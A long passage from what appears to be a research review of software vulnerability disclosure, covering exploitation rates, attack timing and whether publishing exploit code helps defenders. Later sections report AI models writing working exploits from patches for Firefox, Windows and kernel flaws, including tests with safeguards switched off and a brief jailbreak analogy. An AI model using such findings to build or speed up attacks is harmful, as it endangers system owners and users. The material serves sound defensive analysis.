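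A late listing makes attackers look slower than they were, while exploit code mistaken for an attack can make them look faster. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy get a median of 298 days from disclosure to the first evidence of exploitation, excluding bulk listings. VulnCheck gets 80 days and Rapid7 gets 5. These estimates differ too much for a publisher to plan around any one of them. It is safer to assume that if attackers want a flaw, some may have a working exploit within days.

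### Attacks that no catalogue lists

A flaw enters a catalogue when someone notices an attack, identifies the flaw and reports it, so what gets listed depends on who is looking. VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on 61 of its 495 flaws, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. Patchstack, a company that works on the security of the website software WordPress, was most often the first to report exploitation. Website software of this kind accounted for a third of the 495 flaws. VulnCheck links the jump in exploited flaws since 2024 to Patchstack and similar firms issuing many more CVE numbers for WordPress plug-ins.

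Careful attackers who choose their victims are much harder to count. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) describes intrusions with a backdoor called BRICKSTORM, which went unnoticed for 393 days on average. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so investigators often can't tell how the intruder got in and have no flaw to add to a catalogue. Attackers also favour devices such as routers and VPN gateways, which can't run the usual monitoring software. An older study that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure.

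The true exploitation rate must therefore be higher than the recorded one, though nobody knows by how much. If catalogues missed two out of every three exploited flaws, the true rate would be about 4% rather than VulnCheck's 1.4%. Most flaws would still be unexploited, but the unrecorded attacks probably include some of the most damaging.

### Why attackers leave most flaws alone

Arora and colleagues' model asked whether an attack on one flaw would pay. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, asked why an attacker who already has a working exploit would pay for another. Their model covers mass attackers, who go after large numbers of similar computers and don't much care whose they are. At time t, an existing exploit still works on

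Nθe^(−λt)

computers, where

- N is the number of computers the attacker could target
- θ is the share of them that had the flaw at the start
- λ is the rate at which owners patch or otherwise protect them.

A new exploit has a large one-off cost, while continuing to use an old one costs very little. Attackers therefore keep using the old one until patching has cut its earnings enough to make a new one worth the cost.

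Suppose an exploit works on a million computers and owners patch 90% of the still-vulnerable ones every six months. The attacker still has 100,000 targets after six months and 10,000 after a year. A second flaw in the same version of the same program would give access to the same computers, so an exploit for it would cost money and bring in no new victims. A flaw in a different program might give access to 300,000 other computers, so an exploit for it would be worth paying for much sooner. The model predicts that mass attackers will mostly use one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones.

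Allodi and colleagues tested this on records from Symantec's security software, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years each. They looked at pairs of successive attacks on similar computers. The second attack could use the same flaw, a different flaw in another version of the program, or a different flaw in the same version. The model predicts that the first case will be the most common and the last the rarest.

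Repeat attacks on the same flaw were the most common kind for every type of software. The rest of the prediction held for browser plug-ins, but on servers the two kinds of new attack were almost equally common, and office programs had neither. Over the whole dataset, a second attack became more likely to use a new flaw than the old one about 800 days after the first attack.

This is good evidence that mass attackers reuse what works, but it is old. Allodi and colleagues extracted the data in July 2013, and the only browser it covers is Internet Explorer. Symantec recorded only attacks that its software recognised, so it may have missed some of the newest exploits. The model also leaves out targeted attackers, who may be willing to pay for an exploit that works on a single victim.

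The model's explanation also depends on exploits being expensive. Allodi and colleagues treat the attacker who may exploit anything at any time as a special case, in which the cost of a new exploit falls to zero. AI agents that can turn a patch into an attack lower that cost, so if the model is right, the exploitation rate should eventually rise. VulnCheck's ratio hasn't risen so far, but the number of CVEs is growing so fast that the ratio could stay flat even if attackers were exploiting many more of them.

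Attackers who use jailbreaks may be work-averse too. If so, a new jailbreak would add little if older prompts already work on the same model, but the first one to work on a resistant model could attract many users. This is a guess by analogy, since the Symantec data don't cover jailbreaks.

### What a low rate means for one release

Most published flaws have no recorded attacks and probably never will. This is useful to defenders, who can't patch everything at once, and it counts against the idea that every disclosure sets off a wave of attacks. But a publisher is deciding about a particular flaw, and the chance that it will be attacked depends on how many systems have it, how easy it is to exploit and what an attacker would gain.

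Attackers can target one product's flaws at well above the average rate, as they did with OpenEMR, free software for medical records. More than 100 OpenEMR flaws received CVEs in November 2026. VulnCheck published a large batch on 8 November and set up decoy copies of the software in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers were exploiting five flaws within 24 hours. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, six of them new. At most 6% of the new flaws drew attacks, but that is several times the usual rate, and it took less than a month. None of the eight was in CISA's catalogue. VulnCheck had an interest in the findings, since it published many of the flaws, ran the decoys and sells the warnings. Attacks on decoys also don't show how many clinics lost data.

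Each exploited flaw also counts only once in the exploitation rate, whether it has one victim or a million. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 published flaws. Thirteen cause $10,000 of damage each, and one causes $100 million. The average damage is then about $100,000 per published flaw, even though 986 cause none.

Publication didn't cause all of that damage, since some of the attackers didn't need it. The lack of known attacks on the 986 flaws also doesn't prove that publishing them was harmless in itself, because the announcement may have prompted owners to patch some of them before any attacker took an interest.

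## Do attacks rise after a flaw is disclosed or patched?

Attackers usually exploit a flaw sooner once it is public, and for a while they often attack more. It is much less clear whether publication increases total harm. Catalogues of exploited flaws can't answer this because they record the first known attack, not how many followed. Answering it requires counts of attacks over time, and the main studies with such counts use data from 2002 to 2012.

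Arora and colleagues describe an earlier attempt that relied on incident reports. In 2000, William Arbaugh and others fitted a curve in which the total number of incidents grows with the square root of the time since attacks began. If there are 100 incidents in the first month, the total reaches 200 after four months, so attacks become less frequent but don't stop. But the sample was very small, and incident reports leave out attacks that victims didn't notice or report.

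### Attacks on decoy computers

Arora and colleagues avoided the reporting problem by using traffic recorded on 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers. The honeypots ran Windows, Linux and other systems, and the recordings covered nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They searched the recordings for attacks on 328 flaws picked at random from a public catalogue. They linked traffic to flaws using public detection rules from Snort and a site called Whitehats, so they could count only attacks that somebody had written a rule for.

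In each period, a flaw was secret, published without a patch, or patched. A "secret" flaw was not yet public but later got a catalogue entry, and attackers might already have known about it.

When a secret flaw and its patch came out together, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. When a patch came out for a flaw that was already public, attacks fell sharply, then rose slowly but stayed below their earlier level.

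This fits the attacker model in the same paper. A patch for a secret flaw alerts attackers before many users have installed it, and attacks decline as targets run out. Attackers learn less from a patch for a public flaw, so its main effect is to protect users. The slow rise in attacks later may come from better exploit code combined with users who still haven't installed the patch.

On average, the first attack came 16 days after a flaw was published when there was a patch, and 40 days after when there wasn't. Arora and colleagues take this as a sign that patches help attackers build exploits. That is plausible, but software makers may also have been quicker to patch the flaws that attackers wanted most.

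The results depend a good deal on the method. The table gives three sets of estimates from the paper, in attacks per computer per day. None accounts for how long ago the flaw was published or patched.

| Method | Publishing a secret flaw | Patching a published flaw | Patching a secret flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between simple averages | −0.10 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Changes from period to period, compared between groups | +0.74 | −0.48 | +0.25 |
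| Each flaw compared with itself | +0.11 | +0.17 | +0.28 |

The first row is misleading because the patched flaws had been public for almost three years on average, and attackers had lost interest in many of them. In both of the other rows, attacks rise when a secret flaw is disclosed, with or without a patch, but the results differ for patching a flaw that is already public. The sharp fall described above comes from a fourth model, which does allow for elapsed time and estimates that such a patch prevents about 31 attacks per computer per day. That number is hard to take literally, since the average flaw in the sample drew less than one attack a day.

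The estimate of +0.74 for publication is also weaker than it looks. It averages eight comparisons between successive periods, and the first three account for all of it. The largest effect, 2.58, arose mostly because attacks on the secret flaws, the control group, fell by 2.27 a day. Attacks on published flaws rose by only 0.31. Judging by the very large standard error, nearly all of the attacks on secret flaws probably hit a single flaw and then stopped.

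Few secret flaws seem to have been published without a patch during the study. The number of secret flaws fell from 38 to 5 and the number of patched flaws rose from 210 to 244, while the number published but unpatched stayed at about 80. The study is therefore better evidence about publishing a flaw together with its patch than about publishing it alone. The evidence is limited even for flaws published with a patch, because attackers targeted only 44 of the 328 flaws.

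### Zero-days after they become public

Honeypots rarely catch an attacker who chooses victims carefully. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used records from real computers instead. Their employer, the antivirus company Symantec, had records of files downloaded on 11 million Windows machines since February 2008. Bilge and Dumitras took malicious files that Symantec's software could later detect, identified the flaw each one exploited, and searched the old download records for the same files. If a file appeared in the records before its flaw was public, the flaw was a zero-day.

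The 18 zero-days that Bilge and Dumitras studied, which Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also cite, were in use for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Nobody had previously identified 11 of them as zero-days. Before disclosure, 15 of the 18 had reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines in the study. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, depending on the flaw, and the number of different malicious files rose by a factor of at least 183. Bilge and Dumitras think that many malware authors were copying exploits already known to work.

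An increase that large is hard to dismiss, but its exact size means little because Bilge and Dumitras changed measures, counting downloads of malicious files before disclosure and detections by antivirus software afterward. The detection records also began only in December 2009, when nine of the 18 flaws had already been public for at least seven weeks.

The study also has no comparison group. Every flaw in it was under attack before it became public, and people often discover such flaws by noticing the attacks. An exploit is easier to notice when it is spreading, so some of the increase might have happened without any announcement.

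Attackers also respond to disclosures they expect. Bilge and Dumitras mention that attackers sent the exploit used in the 2011 break-in at RSA, a security company, to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public, apparently to get as much use out of it as they could. A simple before-and-after count would treat those attacks as unrelated to disclosure.

### Why more attacks need not mean more damage

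Before disclosure there is no patch, and antivirus software doesn't recognise the attack. Afterwards there is usually some protection, and Symantec's later count includes only attacks that its software detected. The average attack is therefore much less likely to succeed after disclosure. The victims may also differ, since a spy who knows of a secret flaw will probably use it against somebody important.

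In a hypothetical case, spies use a secret flaw against 20 organisations and get into 18 of them, causing $1 million in damage at each, or $18 million in total. Then the flaw becomes public and criminals make 20,000 attempts, a thousand times as many.

- If patches and antivirus software stop 99.5% of the attempts, and each of the 100 victims loses $1,000, the damage is $100,000.
- If they stop only 90%, and each of the 2,000 victims loses $10,000, the damage is $20 million.

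Attacks increase a thousandfold in both cases, but damage falls by more than 99% in the first and rises by about 11% in the second. Even the second case doesn't show that disclosure was a mistake, because the spies would have continued their attacks if nobody had announced the flaw. To judge the decision, we would need to estimate how much damage those attacks would have done, and we can't do that from the Symantec data.

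### Full disclosure against limited disclosure

Most flaws eventually become public, so the practical choice is often how and when to disclose them. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws announced to everyone at once with flaws first reported privately. The study used alerts from intrusion detection systems, which apply detection rules to a company's network traffic. Mitra and Ransbotham's article for LSE's business blog gives the total as 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms. Bhattacharya's summary of the paper for a university seminar dates the alerts to 2006 and 2007.

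The study used separate statistical models for the spread of attacks from firm to firm, the chance that a firm would see its first attack on a given flaw on a given day, and the number of attacks. With full disclosure, attacks spread faster, reached more firms and began earlier, but the total number was about the same.

Attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. Mitra and Ransbotham infer that defenders had protected their systems faster, because attackers give up on attacks that no longer work. They therefore don't conclude that limited disclosure is better. Their inference is reasonable but indirect, since alerts don't show why an attacker stopped, and some attackers may have moved on to a newer flaw.

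Earlier attacks can do more harm even if their number stays the same, because fewer firms are protected when they arrive. If 1,000 attacks arrive when 70% of firms are protected, about 300 succeed. If they arrive when only 40% are protected, about 600 succeed. Full disclosure would be no worse in this respect if it also got 70% of firms protected before the attacks came. Alerts can't show whether this happened in 2006 and 2007, because they mostly record attempts.

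Full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may deliberately strike when security staff are stretched. If that still holds, it matters more now because people report far more flaws.

### Who chooses full disclosure

The main problem with this comparison is that nobody assigned flaws to full or limited disclosure at random. A researcher may go public at once because attackers already seem to know about the flaw, or because the maker has ignored private warnings. In the first case, early attacks would have come anyway, and in the second, they may be due to the maker's delay rather than the announcement. A flaw that a hobbyist finds and posts on a mailing list may also be easy for attackers to find.

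Mitra and Ransbotham used detailed information on each flaw from the US government's vulnerability database, which helps to compare similar flaws. But such databases seldom record why the finder chose to announce a flaw in a particular way. Some of the effect the two researchers attribute to full disclosure could therefore be due to the kind of flaw that gets fully disclosed.

In an earlier chapter, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), Ransbotham and Mitra reported that immediate disclosure shortened the delay before attacks spread, slightly increased the share of firms reached and slightly reduced the total number of attacks. In the 2015 version, they again found the effect on timing, but not the small reduction in volume. According to notes on the blog rud.is from a 2011 talk on the chapter, the presenter told a questioner that the data did not support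 immediate disclosure for all flaws.

A related pair of papers shows the same pattern. Some companies buy flaws from researchers and pass them on privately to the maker. Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008), in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, found that attackers were just as likely to exploit flaws handled this way, but did so later and with fewer alerts. The journal version, which has the same title, reported that the risk of exploitation fell as well. Both versions used two years of alerts, so the finding on risk seems to depend on the details of the analysis, and it is safer not to rely on it.

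### Open-source software

Open-source code is also published, so attackers and defenders can both read it and every fix to it. In a 2010 conference paper, Ransbotham compared attacks on open-source and proprietary software, again using two years of alerts from 960 firms. According to LinuxInsider's *FOSS*, the paper found that attempts to exploit flaws in open-source programs began about three days sooner than attempts on proprietary ones and reached about 50% more of the firms.

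Attackers may learn of a flaw from its fix before the flaw is officially disclosed. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 flaws whose patches are on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In 97.1% of cases, the fix appeared there before the CVE entry, by a median of 18 days. Anyone watching the code could have learned of the flaw in that time. This also makes every comparison that measures time from official disclosure less precise, since some attackers will have had the information earlier.

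The security researcher Dave Aitel rejected Ransbotham's conclusion on the day it was presented. In *Open Source Not Exploited More Often*, Aitel (2010) argued that a single widely attacked flaw in WordPress could skew the result. He also pointed out that Microsoft releases many patches at once, so an attacker needs an exploit for only one of the flaws, and the rest look safe. Open-source projects tend to release each fix when it is ready, so each flaw may be attacked separately.

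Aitel didn't reanalyse the data, so this doesn't prove the result wrong. But the point about bundles is a good one, because it fits how Allodi and colleagues' work-averse attackers would behave. If Aitel is right, part of the difference between open and proprietary software comes from how makers schedule their patches rather than from how much of the code attackers can read.

Ransbotham also found that attackers were more likely to exploit a flaw when a detection signature for it was available, and that these attacks came sooner and reached more firms. He suggested that attackers work backwards from the signature to the flaw. They may well do so, but either of two other things would produce the same correlation even if attackers never looked at signatures. Intrusion detection systems can't easily raise an alert about a flaw for which they have no signature, so attacks on such flaws are less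 likely to be recorded. And the people who write signatures start with the flaws they expect attackers to use.

### Timing and total harm

The three main studies asked different questions, which explains some of their apparent disagreement about the number of attacks.

| Study | Data | Comparison | Timing of attacks | Number of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | 2002–2003 | Secret, published and patched flaws | First attack after 16 days with a patch, 40 without | Rises when a secret flaw comes out; unclear for patching a public one |
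| Bilge and Dumitras | 2008–2012 | The same zero-days before and after disclosure | 42% of the flaws first exploited after disclosure saw it within 30 days | Rises by a factor of 2 to 100,000 |
| Mitra and Ransbotham | 2006–2007 | Full and limited disclosure | Earlier with full disclosure | About the same |

Bilge and Dumitras compared public flaws with secret ones, while Mitra and Ransbotham compared two routes by which flaws become public. Quite possibly, disclosure of any kind brings many more attacks, and the route mainly affects when they come.

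The effect on timing is better supported. It appears in honeypot traffic, antivirus records and network alerts, which have different blind spots, and it held across different versions of the alert studies. But those studies shouldn't count as independent confirmations, because they seem to draw on the same two years of alerts from the same firms. *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (2026) also found that attack traffic aimed at React2Shell, a serious flaw in a popular web framework, climbed quickly after the flaw was announced. However, researchers chose to watch React2Shell because it was serious, so it can't be treated as representative of flaws in general.

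The studies contain almost no evidence about total harm. They count attempts, detections or alerts rather than break-ins or money lost. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this and add that actual damage might have been quite low even where attacks increased, because users may have installed the patch.

Answering this question also requires measuring how quickly defenders update. *Who Patches the Lightning Network?* (2026) does this for a payment network built on Bitcoin, where computers announce details that reveal roughly which software version they run. In one group of computers with an affected version, 1.6% moved to a newer one each week before disclosure and 6.2% did so afterwards. At the first rate, half would still have the flaw after 43 weeks, and at the second, after about 11. Disclosure sped up updates in this group, but 11 weeks is a long time if attackers need only days. The operators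 may also be unusually attentive, since many have their own money at stake.

### How much has changed since

The figures in the older studies shouldn't be applied to 2026. In 2003 an attacker had to reverse-engineer a patch by hand or wait for someone else to do it, but AI agents can now do much of that work. The effect on timing is therefore likely to be stronger today for any flaw that attackers want to exploit.

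The way defenders update software has also changed. Automatic updates were only starting to spread when Arora and colleagues wrote, but they now protect many personal computers before the owner has heard of a flaw. Many of the zero-days that Bilge and Dumitras found were in programs on such computers, such as Microsoft Office and Adobe Reader. The business servers and network devices that feature in recent investigations are often not updated until somebody schedules it. Disclosure therefore probably does less harm than it used to for some products and more for others, and a single average from 2007 or 2012 would not show either change.

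Newer data are better for dating attacks than for counting them. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) takes each flaw's earliest exploitation date from CISA's and VulnCheck's catalogues and keeps it separate from the publication date of any exploit code. This avoids mistaking published code for an attack, but it gives only one exploitation date per flaw and doesn't count later attacks.

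An experiment could deal with selection. An organisation that coordinates disclosure could take flaws that already have patches and randomly choose whether to publish each one's full technical description on the first day or two weeks later. Researchers could then compare attacks, break-ins and patching in the two groups. The trial would need to be large, because attackers ignore most flaws. At VulnCheck's exploitation rate of about 1.4%, a trial with 1,000 flaws would include only about 14 that anyone exploited, so it would have to concentrate on widely used products or run for years.

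## Does publishing working exploit code help defenders?

Publishing working exploit code before a patch exists probably helps attackers more than defenders. The evidence about code published after a patch is much weaker, and AI models are making it less useful to keep the code secret. Attackers can learn from an announcement that a flaw exists, but exploit code saves them most of the work of using it. Exploit code is the closest software counterpart to the full transcript of a successful attack on an AI system, which contains the exact text that worked.

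### Why defenders want exploit code

Patches sometimes fail. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, cites an earlier study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw. A hospital that has exploit code can run it against a spare copy of its system before and after installing a patch to see whether the attack stops working. Patches often lack tests that could do this instead, and 70% of those that *PoCEvolve* examined contained no test files.

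Security teams also use exploit code to write detection rules and to check whether their defences stop an attack. Researchers use it to convince software makers that a flaw is real, and makers have good reason to ask for proof. According to Lbath and colleagues, only about 5% of the reports sent to curl, a file-transfer program, in 2025 were valid. Two programmes that pay people for reporting flaws now require proof with each report.

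However, a researcher can give the maker this proof privately, so publication adds pressure only if the maker has seen the code and still won't act. Helping organisations check a patch is a better reason to publish, because thousands of them may need the test and nobody can vet them all, but they need it only once there is a patch. A test that shows whether a system is vulnerable, without letting anyone take it over, would often be enough.

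### The Cyentia and Kenna study

The most direct evidence comes from the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021). Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first, commissioned the study and supplied data from nearly 500 organisations, whose scanners had found more than 6 billion instances of vulnerabilities on 13 million computers and other devices. Fortinet, which makes firewalls, and several other sources provided records of attacks.

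The study covered 59,695 CVEs published from 2017 to 2020. Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of them, attackers had exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% were in both groups. Attackers had therefore exploited about one in five of the flaws with public code, but only about one in 40 of the rest. But roughly two thirds of the exploited flaws had no known public code.

An earlier report, the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6*, had followed 473 exploited flaws from 2019. Exploitation came an average of 47 days earlier when exploit code preceded the patch. The institute proposed three hypotheses, which it tested in the later study:

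- Early code prompts owners to fix the flaw sooner, which helps defenders.
- Early code helps security companies write detection rules sooner, so defenders notice attacks that would otherwise have gone unseen for longer.
- Early code lets attackers start sooner.

In data covering more flaws and a longer period, the average gap grew to 98 days, with a median of 90. The Cyentia Institute warned against relying too much on the exact number, because the gap widens the longer researchers track the flaws.

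The evidence went against the first hypothesis. Owners took an average of 63 days to repair flaws when exploit code came before the patch, compared with 53 days when the patch came first. Repairs were also faster on two other measures when the patch came first.

To test the second hypothesis, the analysts looked at what happened when security companies switched on a new detection rule. If attacks had been going on unseen, detections should have jumped immediately. For 17% of the flaws, some organisation detected an attack on the rule's first day, but fewer than 0.2% of all detections fell on that day. Detection rules also tended to appear later when exploit code was published before the patch. The analysts suspected that early release had disrupted the coordination that normally gets rules out quickly.

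The 0.2% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If attacks arrived at a constant rate for two years, the first day would account for only 0.14% of them, even if attackers had been just as active before the rule existed. The figure shows there was no burst of detections on the first day, but it can't rule out earlier, undetected attacks. The late arrival of the rules is a better argument against the second hypothesis.

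For the third, the analysts compared exploited flaws with and without public code. Those with code drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity, and six times as many organisations detected it. Among flaws that let an attacker run commands on a remote computer, those with code drew nearly 30 times as much activity. The institute concluded that releasing code before a patch harms defenders. It claimed to have ruled out every other hypothesis that might explain the 98 days, but it had tested only two others.

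### Is the code the cause?

Exploit writers and attackers are drawn to the same flaws. If a flaw is easy to use and sits in a popular web server, both will probably take an interest, and attacks would be common even if nobody published code. In its earlier report, the Cyentia Institute reasoned similarly that so much exploit code appears around the day of a patch because everyone realises at the same time that the flaw matters. It also found that 21% of the flaws with public code were under attack before the code appeared, so the code can't have started those attacks. Comparing only flaws of one type, as the later study did, doesn't account for differences in how popular the affected software is.

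As with Ransbotham's signatures, the fifteenfold difference may partly reflect what network sensors can detect, since exploit code makes detection rules easier to write. The sensors also record attempts against organisations that don't run the vulnerable program, and red-team exercises, so some of the difference may come from defenders testing themselves with the published code.

The 98-day figure has a different problem, because it is counted from the patch's release. Suppose attackers always strike 30 days after exploit code appears.

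- One flaw gets a patch on 1 March and public code on 11 March. The attack comes on 10 April, 40 days after the patch.
- Another gets public code on 1 March and a patch on 30 April. The attack comes on 31 March, 30 days before the patch.

The second attack came 70 days earlier relative to the patch than the first, although the attackers were no faster. The gap between attack and patch still matters to owners, who often can't do much until they have a patch. But a maker that is slow to release a patch can cause that gap as easily as a researcher who publishes too soon.

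Late patches might explain the slower repairs too. The study counted repair time from the day the CVE appeared, so its figures included any wait for a patch. The earlier report counted from the patch's release and still found slower repairs when the code came first, which partly answers this objection. A different mix of products could also explain a ten-day gap. In the later study, organisations took about 22 days to fix half of their Google and Microsoft flaws, but about 900 days for Linux and SAP, a maker of business software.

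The study also measured how fast owners installed patches, not how fast makers wrote them, so it didn't test whether publishing exploit code pushes reluctant makers to act. The Cyentia Institute nonetheless treated the slower repairs as evidence that early code doesn't speed up the release of patches. A researcher who publishes code to force a maker to act may still be right to do so.

Kenna also had an interest in the results, because its software supports the kind of work the study recommends. The study advises organisations to track published exploit code and first fix the flaws it targets. This advice is sensible even if the code causes no attacks, since a flaw with public code is much more likely to be one that attackers use.

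Despite these problems, early exploit code probably helps attackers. They can use it while few owners have a way to fix the flaw, and the institute looked for two benefits to defenders and found neither in its data. The size of the effect is much less certain, and neither the 98 days nor the factor of 15 can be used as an estimate of what publication causes.

### Code published after the patch

The institute's conclusion applies to exploit code released before a patch. Its timing tests compared releasing code early with releasing it later, so they can't show whether releasing it later is better or worse than not releasing it at all.

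When the patch came before the exploit code, patching stayed ahead of the spread of attacks for most of the period. In the earlier report, attackers had the advantage for about nine of the 15 months across all the flaws, and for 12 months when the exploit code came before the patch.

The analysts judged which side had the "upper hand" by comparing the share of vulnerable machines that owners had fixed with the share of eventual targets that attackers had reached. If owners have fixed half of their machines and attackers have reached four of the ten organisations they will ever reach, defenders are ahead by 50% to 40%. They would be ahead by the same amount if attackers had reached 4,000 out of 10,000. The measure shows which side is moving faster, but not how many victims there are.

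The factor of 15 comes from a comparison that includes exploit code published both before and after patches. Based on this comparison, the Cyentia Institute suggested that publishing exploit code at all might help attackers more than defenders. That goes too far, because the difference in popularity affects this comparison more than any other in the study.

Its practical advice was more moderate. It recommended leaving some time between the patch and the exploit code, and praised Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, for giving organisations an extra 30 days to patch before it publishes full details. In the earlier report, owners had fixed about half of their vulnerable machines a month after a patch and 80% after five months. A 30-day delay would therefore protect many machines, but a large minority would still be exposed months later.

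### How soon someone else publishes

Delaying the publication of exploit code helps defenders only if nobody else publishes it first. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) covers six years of CVEs and two public collections of exploits. Of 75,807 flaws, 3,164 (about 4%) had public exploit code. The median time until the code appeared was two days, but the mean was 91 days because some exploits came out very late.

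These numbers are a reason for researchers to check whether exploit code is already public. If it is, a second version probably adds little for attackers. But about 96% of the flaws had no public exploit, and for one of those, one person's decision to publish could change what attackers can get. Householder and colleagues also found that some types of flaw are much more likely than others to attract exploit writers, which is another reason to doubt that the Cyentia comparison isolates the effect of the code.

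AI has not made public exploit code appear sooner. Lbath and colleagues searched three large exploit collections and found that code appeared a median of five days after the CVE record in 2026, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025. However, the mix of flaws may have changed as the number of CVEs grew, which could affect the comparison. The collections also miss any exploits that attackers write with AI and keep private.

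### When a model can write the exploit

The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* points out that working back from a patch to an exploit used to be slow work for specialists. Withholding exploit code has therefore given owners time to install the patch.

The 2024 GPT-4 experiment by Fang and colleagues, mentioned above, was the first sign of change. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes a follow-up in which teams of agents also exploited unpublished flaws. Later tests used larger samples or harder targets.

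Some of these tests started from a public description. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, gave an AI system 841 recent CVE entries, and it produced a working exploit for 51% of them at an average cost of $2.77. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026) reports higher rates. Its human judges rated the quality of the AI's exploits 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for exploits written by people.

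Other tests started from the patch, and two of these targeted programs that are much harder to break into. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on patched flaws in Windows and the Firefox browser. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a similar test on Firefox in October 2026 with GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

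| Test | What the AI received | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ullah and colleagues | CVE entry | 841 flaws from 2024 and 2025 | 428 exploits (51%) |
| *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* | CVE description and vulnerable code | Two sets of flaws | 82.9% and 54.3% |
| *Patch-to-PoC* | Patch | 100 Linux kernel flaws | 56 triggered in a single run |
| *PoCEvolve* | Fix and surrounding code | 190 flaws in JavaScript packages | 58.4% with an older model, 85.3% with a newer one |
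| Xiao and colleagues | Patch | Firefox and Windows | Working exploits within hours |
| Epoch AI | Fixes not yet shipped to users | Firefox | Working exploits for six releases |

The success rates can't be ranked, because "success" ranges from crashing a kernel to taking control through a browser. Within a single test, the choice of model made a large difference. In *PoCEvolve*, when the models were simply asked for an exploit, without the paper's special method, the older one succeeded on 19.5% of the flaws and the newer one on 77.9%. Some of these flaws are years old, so the models may have seen exploits for them in training, but that can't explain the kernel results. Kernel attempts took an average of 19 minutes and cost an average of $4.

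News reports give different totals for Anthropic's working exploits, though they may be counting different things. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Mythos Preview, then a restricted model, produced 16 for Firefox and Windows. The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* reports 18 from 21 Microsoft flaws, the first after 31 minutes, at under $2,000 each. Both articles describe work that took hours. Anthropic's public models also produced some working exploits after the testers switched off the safeguards.

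According to The Stack, Microsoft had rated 14 of the flaws as "less likely" or "unlikely" to be exploited. System owners who use these ratings to decide which patches can wait may need to reconsider that practice, since Microsoft presumably assumed that a person would have to write the exploit.

Epoch AI's result is more worrying in one respect, because Firefox is open-source and its fixes can be read before the next version reaches users. Lbath and colleagues note that GLM 5.3 used only information that was public at the time. An attacker could have a working exploit before any ordinary user had a patch to install, even if everyone involved had withheld exploit code. This is close to the situation in which the Cyentia data looked worst for defenders. The Linux kernel has a similar gap. *Patch-to-PoC* notes that a fix often takes dozens of days to get from the main project to the versions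 people run.

### What withholding code still buys

Suppose owners fix half of their machines in the first month after a patch is released. If an attacker needs a month to write an exploit by hand, withholding the code gives owners time to fix half of the machines. If a model can write the exploit in one day, they have time to fix only about 2%.

Cost matters as well as time. In the earlier example based on Arora and colleagues' model, an attacker who had to spend $5,000 on an exploit gave up once owners had protected 40% of the vulnerable computers. At $2,000, the most that The Stack gives for one of Anthropic's exploits, the attack becomes unprofitable at 70%, compared with 90% when the code is public and free. Withholding the code would still make a real difference in this example. If the price of an AI-written exploit fell to $100, the attack would become unprofitable at 89%, and withholding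 the code would make almost no difference.

These sums assume that the attacker's model succeeds. The kernel agent failed on 44 of 100 flaws in its main run, and published exploit code for one of those would help attackers a good deal. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic itself pointed out that attackers with an exploit must still take other steps, such as finding targets. These obstacles may help explain why Lbath and colleagues found no clear drop in the time from disclosure to recorded attack in 2026.

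AI also weakens the case for publishing, because defenders can use the same tools to write their own tests. PoCEvolve's developers intended it for this purpose, and its most successful version cost about 12 cents per flaw. A hospital may have no one who can run such a system, and commercial models may refuse to help, as they did when Hugging Face investigated its break-in. But a security company could write the test once and give its customers a tool that only checks for the flaw.

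The best delay before publishing exploit code depends mainly on how quickly people install the patch. If a product updates itself, more than half of the machines may be patched within 30 days. Some products in the Cyentia data took 900 days to reach the halfway point. For a product like that, owners would have patched only a few per cent of the machines after 30 days, and an attacker with a good model wouldn't need to wait for the published code.

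## Did the flaws that AI found in 2026 bring more attacks once disclosed?

Nobody has yet found a rise in attacks caused by disclosing the flaws that AI found in 2026, although the best study could easily have missed a small one. Most of the evidence comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model can find software flaws and write exploits for them with little human help. The 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, were to use it for defensive work on their own products and on open-source software. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organisations joined in June.

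Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by late May. They published only some of these, but in June the launch partners and IBM published more than four times as many flaws as in an average month of 2025.

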